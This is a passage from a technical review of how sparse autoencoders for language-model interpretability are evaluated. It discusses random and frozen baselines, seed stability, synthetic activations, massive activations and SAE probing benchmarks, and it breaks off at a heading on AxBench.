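In causal editing, a useless SAE can score nearly 0.5. One frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE for Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy equal to guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, probably because an edit with no effect gets a full score for leaving other attributes alone and zero for changing the chosen one. The fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored only 0.527 on the same model. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b, trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The baselines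 tie with the trained SAEs there because the trained SAEs barely edit the model. Of the three settings, a tie is surprising only at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where the trained SAE scored 0.72, and only the soft-frozen SAE matched it.

Whether that tie is damaging depends on how random a soft-frozen latent really is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any latent. For a cosine of 0.8 in 2,304 dimensions, the probability per latent is at most

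$$e^{-2304 \times 0.8^2 / 2} \approx 10^{-320},$$

and having 73,728 latents hardly changes this. But the calculation only rules out a perfect match. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can have the form $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $u$ is any unit-length direction at right angles to $r$. If training turns $u$ toward a true feature, the latent's cosine with that feature is about 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of 0.02, so such a latent has learned a great deal about the feature.

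A stricter version of the baseline partly addresses this objection. Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine between each latent's decoder direction and its initial direction to 0.95, so a latent could reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature orthogonal to its initial direction. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the causal-editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. The causal-editing score is therefore rather insensitive to the decoder directions, although the encoder was still free to learn.

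The free encoder matters even more for probing and automated interpretation, because both metrics depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn good detectors in its encoder, so a high probing score may reflect real learning. The frozen-encoder SAE is the fairer baseline for these metrics, and it does worse on them. It has the lowest 1-sparse probing score in the table, and only about 30% of its latents have an interpretation score above 0.7.

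### What a tie can establish

Suppose a baseline that has learned no true features gets the same score as a trained SAE. The effect on the evidence follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{features} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{no features} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{features})}{P(\text{no features})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{features})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{no features})}.$$

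If the score is equally likely with and without true features, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The score is then no evidence for or against the trained SAE having found features. Similarly, if people who have never studied French pass a French exam as often as fluent speakers do, passing doesn't show that someone is fluent, even though some who pass are.

Korznikov and colleagues accept this limit and describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. But they also infer that the TopK SAE's success on synthetic data does not carry over to language models, since frozen TopK SAEs also came close to fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2b. This inference fails because metrics that cannot detect whether an SAE has recovered features also cannot show that a TopK SAE has lost its advantage.

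The argument also depends on the baseline having learned no true features, which is doubtful for an SAE with a free encoder or a soft-frozen decoder. Researchers could check this by training the same baselines on synthetic activations and measuring how many features they recover. If a baseline recovered many, a tie with it would be weak evidence against the metric.

Explained variance separates trained SAEs from the baselines more reliably than any other metric. But in the synthetic test, SAEs explained 71% of the variance while recovering less than a tenth of the features, so an SAE can score well and still miss most of them. A gap between a trained SAE and a random baseline therefore shows that training helped, but it may have improved only reconstruction.

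Korznikov and colleagues recommend testing new SAE designs by training all three baselines on the same data, repeating the comparison with several seeds and examining the gap on each metric separately. Their results support this more modest use of the baselines. For example, a probing accuracy of 0.72 is easier to interpret when the reader knows that a random encoder reaches 0.64.

### SAEs trained on random language models

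The frozen baselines keep the trained language model and weaken the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary TopK SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. A metric that measures whether an SAE has found what a model learned should give these SAEs low scores.

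Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made random versions in several ways. One used the weights from before training. Another replaced every trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A variant of this kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input vector each time it appeared.

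In their version of automated interpretation, a language model was given a latent's description and texts with some tokens highlighted, and had to identify which highlighted tokens activated the latent. In many settings, and especially for the larger models, trained and random networks scored similarly, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction metrics also looked similar. For the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower.

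The control suggests where the high scores come from. In a random network, a given word still enters as the same vector each time, and the random layers transform it in a consistent way. A latent can therefore learn to respond to one word, and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also show why sparse structure can survive random weights. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$ with $z$ mostly zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

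$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse features with new directions. In toy experiments, a small random network with nonlinear steps even made some of its inputs easier to reconstruct with few latents. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure in the text or create it.

A different measure did separate the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

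$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v),$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $v$. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, however, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

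The latest version of the paper makes a narrower claim than its original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, might suggest. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average interpretation score does not show that an SAE has captured what a trained model learned, though they do not claim that SAEs fail to capture it. The score may even be accurate for an SAE on a random network, since its latents do respond to the words in their descriptions, but an easily described latent is not proof of something the network learned.

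### The reply from SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues, who built SAEBench, repeated the comparison with more metrics. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with its trained weights and once with its initial random weights. The SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher on most metrics, and the gaps were especially clear in sparse probing and SCR. But on targeted probe perturbation, the SAEs on the random model scored higher.

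Sparse probing and SCR separate the two models because they test for particular concepts, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. Latents that respond only to single words are easy to describe but carry limited information about such concepts. The random model's activations also contain less of this information. An ordinary probe on the whole activation reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so even a good SAE on the random model starts at a disadvantage.

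This weakens the reply, because part of the gap comes from the language models and would exist without any SAE. Karvonen and colleagues themselves advise caution, since they designed most of their metrics to compare SAEs on the same model. Their example is targeted probe perturbation, which measures changes in probe accuracy. The probes for the random model start from a much lower accuracy, so equal changes do not mean the same thing in both models.

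The reply shows that some SAEBench metrics depend on what a language model has learned, which Heap and colleagues' interpretation scores often did not. It does not address Korznikov and colleagues' result, because they compared trained and frozen SAEs on the same activations. Sparse probing can distinguish a trained language model from a random one and still be poor at distinguishing a good SAE from a bad one.

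### SAEs from different random seeds

If an SAE discovers the features of a model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should discover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, as MCC pairs latents with features. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

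By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents trained on Llama-3-8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Shared latents had better interpretation scores on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

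These results also limit an explanation proposed by Korznikov and colleagues. In their experiments, most of the improvement in reconstruction came in the first 5% of training, when decoder directions were still close to their random starts. They suggest that SAEs may reconstruct well mainly by making small adjustments to random directions. But if two latents have unrelated random starts and each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its own, they can reach a cosine of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ with each other, even if both move toward the same feature. The latents that Paulo and Belrose count as shared must have moved much further from their starts. Small adjustments could still account for many of the unshared ones.

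Researchers later tested whether SAEs agree on something larger than single latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures suggest more agreement than Paulo and Belrose's, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and did not require the encoder directions to match.

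Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an SAE can behave well without having reproducible features.

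Although individual unstable latents did not reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of all the unstable latents together occupied a similar subspace in each SAE. A synthetic test shows how this can happen. The researchers generated activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a shared plane. SAEs trained from different seeds consistently recovered the other 80 features. The SAEs also recovered the plane but divided it differently, and a latent for one of its features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of latents fit the data about equally well because the 20 directions lie in only two dimensions.

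The same explanation may hold for GPT-2, but the evidence there is weaker. The unstable directions spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on such a large subspace still leaves many possible choices of latents within it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a possible mechanism, but not that it produces every unstable latent.

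Checking stability across seeds catches some failures that other metrics miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although interpretation scores could remain high. The check should also catch Korznikov and colleagues' decoder baselines, because frozen random decoders from different seeds share almost no directions and soft-frozen ones fall well short of the 0.7 threshold.

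A latent that is stable across seeds can still be wrong. Standard L1 SAEs were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, with 0.3% to 0.6% of latents unstable, but they matched the true directions worst in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic test. If the training loss favors a mistake, SAEs trained from different seeds can all make it. Absorption is a likely example, since it lets the SAE use one fewer active latent whatever the starting weights.

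## The view that synthetic activations are too unlike real ones

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about SAEs from synthetic activations, because the standard generator only adds up fixed, randomly chosen directions. It may leave out difficulties that would make an SAE fail on real activations, or structure that a sound method needs to work.

### Early success on toy data, then trouble on a real network

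In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture used a simple L1 SAE to recover known features from data they had generated from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. The SAE recovered the features well across a roughly tenfold range of L1 penalties, and with dictionaries one to eight times as large as the number of features.

Nobody can directly check whether an SAE has recovered the true features of a real network, so the researchers looked for other signs that had accompanied good settings on the toy data. On that data, latents began to die when the dictionary was larger than the number of features. The reconstruction error stayed level over a range of penalties and then jumped. Two SAEs of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one had the right number of latents.

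They then trained SAEs on a small six-layer language model, where these signs were missing or unclear. In the layer they took as typical, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, the error didn't show a clear best setting, and SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different directions.

The team listed several possible causes. The SAEs might have been too small or trained too briefly. The generator might also have missed some properties of real activations. A real feature might be a spread of directions instead of a single one, and real activations might contain background noise. The network might also store far more than two features per dimension, with different frequencies and correlations.

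Readers of the post argued about which assumption had failed. Charlie Steiner thought two features per dimension were too few. Tom Lieberum agreed, and one of the authors replied that stronger interference "probably does explain a lot about the mismatch". Ryan Greenblatt asked why all features had the same scale, and why the team had not let a small network learn its own superposition. The author conceded the point about scale but thought random directions in 256 dimensions were about as far apart as learned ones would be. Another reader noticed that the generator correlated only the probabilities of features, so once those were set, each feature occurred independently of the others.

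Lieberum also objected, more generally, that the team had not derived its assumptions from measurements of real activations, so when the method had problems, nobody could tell which assumption had caused them.

In a later comment, an author attributed much of the trouble to training instead. He strongly suspected undertraining and regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which had made good settings harder to find. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the generator was at fault, but it shows that we can't tell the cause of a mismatch between toy and real results from the mismatch alone.

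### Synthetic activations inside GPT-2

One way to compare synthetic activations with real ones is to put both into a language model and see how its later layers respond. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, did this with the smallest version of GPT-2. They took the activation $A$ of the last token in a ten-token text, at an early layer, and pushed it toward a target in 100 small steps:

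$$A_n = A + 0.5\,n\,D.$$

Here $D$ is the unit-length direction from $A$ to the target, and $n$ is the step number. At each step they measured how far the final-layer activation had moved. It usually moves slowly at first and then jumps. Earlier work had found that the jump comes sooner when the target is another real activation than when it is a random point, so the timing of the jump can serve as a test of realism.

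Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic targets from an SAE's latents. For a "bag of latents", they ran $A$ through the SAE and swapped each active latent for another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. For a structured target, they also matched angles. They replaced the strongest latent with one at a typical angle to it, then chose the other replacements so that each had the same cosine with the new strongest latent as the latent it replaced had with the old one. As a cruder comparison, they picked latents at random.

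The table shows the average step at which the jump was steepest. It also gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance from the results for real targets, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Target | Average step of the jump | KS distance, fixed steps | KS distance, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point with realistic mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
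| Latents picked at random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Bag of latents | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, the bag of latents behaved only somewhat more like a real activation than a random point did. It had the right number of latents, the right strengths and roughly the right firing rates, but the swap scrambled which latents appear together and the angles between them. Restoring some of the angles closed most of the gap. LASR Labs, the London research program where the team worked, concluded in a summary of the project that an activation's internal structure matters as well as which latents are active.

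The last column makes the role of geometry less certain. Structured targets lie closer to the starting activation than bags of latents do, and a shorter distance makes the jump come earlier. When the team divided the whole path to each target into 100 equal parts, the structured targets were only slightly better than the bags, so some of their advantage with fixed steps came from distance. Latents picked at random came closer to matching real activations than either, although the paper's text ranks them last. No type of synthetic target matched the real activations in either version.

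A second experiment showed a clearer difference. The team started from each type of activation, pushed it toward a random point, and recorded how far it had to go before the final layer changed by a set amount. Real activations were the most resistant to small pushes. The structured activations were no more resistant than random points, and the bags of latents were the least resistant. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of these differences.

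These results come from one early layer of one small model. They also measure how GPT-2 responds to synthetic activations, which may differ from how well an SAE learns from them. An SAE might do equally well on two kinds of data that GPT-2 treats differently. To show that the generator distorts a test of SAEs, researchers need to find a property that the synthetic data lacks and that affects the SAE itself.

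### Features that form curves and surfaces

In the standard formula, a feature can vary only in strength, but some concepts seem to vary in direction too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that differed mainly in one concept, such as a day, an age, a temperature or a color. The activations for each concept formed a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold, with similar values close together. The days of the week, for example, formed a loop.

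A curve in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers moved activations gradually from one value to the next, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". The model's answer probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model also uses the positions between the two values.

Bhalla and colleagues generalize the standard formula to

$$a = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

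where $S$ is the set of active concepts, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ gives the vector for that position. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the standard formula.

An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of latents that span the space containing it and are all active at every position. Alternatively, each latent can cover one stretch of the manifold. For the days of the week, one latent might respond around Monday and another around Thursday. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calls this second arrangement tiling and shows why an SAE might do it. On points from a simple circle, L1 SAEs could keep reducing their loss slightly by adding latents, each active on a shorter stretch. A wider SAE may therefore use its extra latents to divide a concept it already represents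 into finer pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs usually mix the two solutions, with many redundant latents that each cover part of the manifold. They suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds, because the same curve can be divided in many equally good ways. Curved features are also a problem for MCC, because they have no single correct direction to compare a latent with. Tests on data from a standard generator can't reveal these problems, because all of its features are straight.

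It is still unclear how common curved features are. The examples are concepts with an obvious order or cycle, and the researchers chose sentences that vary along that order or cycle. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks follow their formula exactly, and they describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope".

### Error that remains as SAEs grow

Another difference appears in the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, sometimes called its dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this error in two. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation as well as any linear map can:

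$$a - \hat{a} = Ba + n.$$

The predicted part, $Ba$, is the linear error, and the remainder, $n$, is the nonlinear error. In SAEs for two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, the linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error at a given L0. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the fitted trend for total error levels off at about 19% of the activations' variance as SAEs get wider. Nonlinear error makes up about 12 of those 19 percentage points. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed nonlinear error.

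Engels and colleagues distinguish three sources of SAE error: features for which the SAE has no latent, a dense part of the activation, and mistakes the SAE introduces when it estimates the features it does have latents for. Their simulations suggest that the nonlinear error consists mostly of this third kind, so it is not direct evidence that real activations contain nonlinear features, which no sum of sparse directions can express.

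The simulations provide better evidence against standard generators. Engels and colleagues needed data with a known answer to check that their method could separate the sources of error, so they used a trained SAE's reconstructions as the activations. These vectors are exact sums of known directions, but real text determines which directions occur together. The team then added one kind of noise to represent the dense part and another to represent the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates correlated closely with the true amounts (0.98 and 0.90).

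They then ran the same check on synthetic activations from a standard generator with 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, about 100 of them active at once. To imitate SAEs of different sizes, they left out varying numbers of features. With the linear prediction added back, the variance explained should have stayed level across sizes, but it dipped at intermediate sizes even though the data contained no noise.

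The same method worked on one kind of synthetic data and failed on another, although both satisfied the linear representation hypothesis. A researcher who had tried only random directions might have dropped a method that works on more realistic data. Engels and colleagues suspect that random vectors lack the structure of SAE latents, but they did not isolate the property responsible.

### Massive activations

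Real activations also contain a few enormous values, which early layers in many language models write into a few dimensions at certain tokens. These tokens then serve as attention sinks, which the model attends to by default. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how these values affect SAEs in ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. In most experiments they trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer, with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as dimensions.

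Because of the massive values, activations vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these middle layers, so an SAE can get an excellent explained variance by reconstructing little else. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside PC1}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

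For Qwen-2.5-7B this ratio was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

Massive values also affect which latents look important. Suppose PC1 points along $(1, 0)$ and an SAE must reconstruct $(6, 0)$. It could use one latent along $(1, 0)$ at strength 6, or two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each at strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, because the pair's second components cancel. But if a researcher deletes one of the pair, an error of 4 appears in the second dimension, where PC1 has no component. The deleted latent then looks important, although another training run may represent PC1 with a different pair.

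Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they deleted each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When they removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside PC1, the total damage was still 71% to 107% of the original across the nine models they tested, as the cancellation account predicts.

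TopK training doesn't penalize strength, so the two solutions in the example have the same loss. With an L1 penalty, the single latent has the lower loss, because its strength of 6 is less than the pair's total of 10. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 latents that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity. Standard L1 SAEs scored between 95% and 100% on every model in the comparison. A synthetic test without massive values would not reveal this weakness of TopK SAEs, and TopK was the most successful design in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

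Delisle and Tan fix this by removing PC1 before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

The two Gemma models, where PC1 held 70% and 78% of the variance, already had stable top latents before the correction. Some published SAEs avoid most of the distortion because their developers normalized the activations or left out extreme ones. Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of all latents reappeared across seeds, so massive activations don't explain most of the disagreement between SAEs.

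### Adding one property at a time

Defenders of synthetic tests can reply that each missing property is a reason to improve the generator. The Conjecture team had planned to do this in 2022 by changing the toy data until the results resembled those from the language model.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* is the best example so far. It investigates why some SAEs have so many dead latents by adding to synthetic activations a dimension with a large, nearly constant value on every token, unlike the massive values above, which appear only at certain tokens. If that value is always near 1,000, the dimension initially contributes about −10 to the pre-activation of a latent with a weight of −0.01 on it. If the other dimensions contribute only a few units, the latent is dead from the start. It can revive during training only as the SAE's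 bias learns the mean activation, which takes impractically long when the mean is very large.

The paper measures the problem by $\gamma$, the size of the mean activation divided by the size of its variation. For a new SAE tested on 100,000 samples, the predicted share of latents that stay at zero on every sample is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. This gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and about 39% at $\gamma = 15$. A TopK SAE loses still more, because other latents always win the competition for the $k$ places.

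Synthetic activations with a controlled $\gamma$ followed the formula closely. On real activations from 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents that never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that are never selected. On AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model, subtracting the mean activation cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. The synthetic test isolated a cause of dead latents, and both the cause and the remedy carried over to real networks. However, the worst cases were biological and vision models, and the researchers could train SAEs without dead latents on all their language models.

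Other extensions include the generator by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which covers correlation and hierarchy. Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from sparse mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions. SAEs captured these manifolds best at an L0 of about 4 and split them up at lower or higher values. Engels and colleagues' simulations add dense noise and realistic combinations of features. For massive activations, Delisle and Tan proved that a TopK SAE can reconstruct a single isolated direction in infinitely many ways, and tested the consequences on real models.

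Adding properties to synthetic activations one at a time shows what each does alone, but in a real network they occur together. For example, a curved feature may be harder to find when one direction accounts for 99% of the variance. Researchers also have to discover a property in real activations before they can add it, and nobody has a complete list of these properties.

Engels and colleagues built synthetic data from a trained SAE. This avoids the need for a list because the data keep much of the structure of real activations, but they also keep the SAE's mistakes. If the original SAE merged "dog" and "golden retriever" into one latent, the merged direction counts as a true feature in the new data, and an SAE that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

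## The view that practical tasks should decide

Synthetic tests and proxy metrics are meant to show whether an SAE has found a model's true features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ask instead whether SAEs help with work that people already need done. They argue that if SAEs improve our understanding of neural networks, SAEs should beat existing methods on some real task where success is hard to fake. Researchers can run such a test without knowing the true features, and it also shows when a gain in reconstruction or synthetic recovery makes no practical difference.

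Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing as the task because researchers already use probes, for example to look for deception, and because SAEs could plausibly help. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't hold more information about a label than the activation does. But a probe on a Gemma-2-9B activation has about 3,500 weights, and when training examples are few or mislabeled, many bad choices of weights fit them well. If one latent already represents the concept, a probe that uses only a few latents has much less to learn. They therefore expected SAE probes to do worse than ordinary probes when data were plentiful and clean, but hoped they would do better when data were scarce or mislabeled.

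### A test on 113 datasets

The team collected 113 datasets of texts, each labeled with answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy, whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

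The SAE probes were k-sparse probes with $k = 16$ or $k = 128$. The researchers chose the latents whose average values differed most between the positive and negative training examples. They did this for SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. Five baseline methods worked on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' main principal components
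- nearest neighbors, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They scored every probe by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

An SAE probe that wins on some datasets is useful only if a researcher can tell in advance which datasets those are. The team built this requirement into a design they call the "quiver of arrows". They picked the baseline with the best AUC on validation data, which they had held back from training, and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the choice. The benefit of SAEs is

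$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines}),$$

where "best" always means best on the validation data. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.88 in testing, while logistic regression scores 0.90 in both. The researcher would choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02, so an extra method can make the final choice worse.

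With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe performed best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. The table shows the four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Candidates with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
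| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Candidates with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Logistic regression better |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind from the training texts, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Logistic regression better |

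The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so researchers could not have used it to choose a method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the team repeated every condition except covariate shift and again found that SAEs gave no benefit on average, although they did clearly better on a few datasets. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also got a negative result when they tried using SAE probes to detect harmful intent.

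In the quiver design, several methods often had perfect validation scores when there were very few examples. The team broke ties in favor of the SAE probe, so the choice was partly arbitrary in those cases. Including several SAE probes also gave them more chances to score well in validation by luck. But these issues don't explain the overall result, because baselines also averaged higher when the team compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

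The study also supports the complaint about proxy metrics. It tested eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024. Reconstruction at a given L0 improved over that period, but probing scores on Gemma-2-2B rose only slightly with newer designs, and the trend was not statistically significant.

### Advantages that shrank with better comparisons

Two members of the team, Kantamneni and Engels, had first reached the opposite conclusion. In a blog post, *SAE Probing*, they tested SAE probes on more than 60 datasets and called them a useful addition to the toolkit. The probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and with more noise they won on over 60%. The post now opens with a note that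 the results have become "substantially more negative".

When data was scarce, the win rate was misleading because SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses there. A researcher who couldn't tell the two apart would gain little. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report the same problem on the noisy datasets. When they chose between methods by validation score instead of comparing the best test scores, they could not reliably pick the better one, and concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

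However, both the post and the paper compared SAE probes with logistic regression, so a stronger baseline does not clearly explain the label-noise result. The SAE changed from one with a million latents to one with 16,000. The number of latents the probe used, its penalty and the collection of datasets also changed. Some of the original advantage may have depended on the particular SAE.

A stronger baseline did change the result for probes that read a whole text. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. For the SAE probes, they summarized each text by the highest value each latent reached on any token. For the baseline, they did the same with each dimension of the activation, which gives a poor summary because a single dimension seldom means anything by itself.

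Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes could use every token and the baselines still read only the last one, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. The team then gave the baseline a better way to use the whole text. It scores a text by

$$\sum_t w_t\,(a_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{a_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{a_s \cdot q}},$$

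where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training sets both $v$, the direction that indicates the concept, and $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets. Once this probe joined the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage had come from letting only one side read the whole text.

The other promising results concerned faults in datasets. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single latent reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space, so a probe could succeed without learning anything about style.

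The ordinary logistic-regression probe could expose the same fault, although at first it seemed that only an SAE could. Neel Nanda, the senior author, suggested running the probe on unrelated text. The team applied it to 2.8 million tokens from The Pile, and the tokens with the highest scores were also mostly punctuation. However, the researchers tried this only after they had learned from the SAE what to expect.

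The second fault was in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including some that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." When three language models labeled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. Logistic regression also found mislabeled sentences, including the tobacco example.

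In this case, part of the SAE's advantage remained. On the sentences where the majority vote contradicted CoLA, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because one latent has little capacity to learn the labeling errors. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones. The corrected labels are also uncertain. When five linguistics students judged CoLA sentences, their combined verdicts disagreed with only 13% of the labels, and Kantamneni and Engels found that the language models' answers depended on the wording of the instructions.

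### AxBench and the steering dispute

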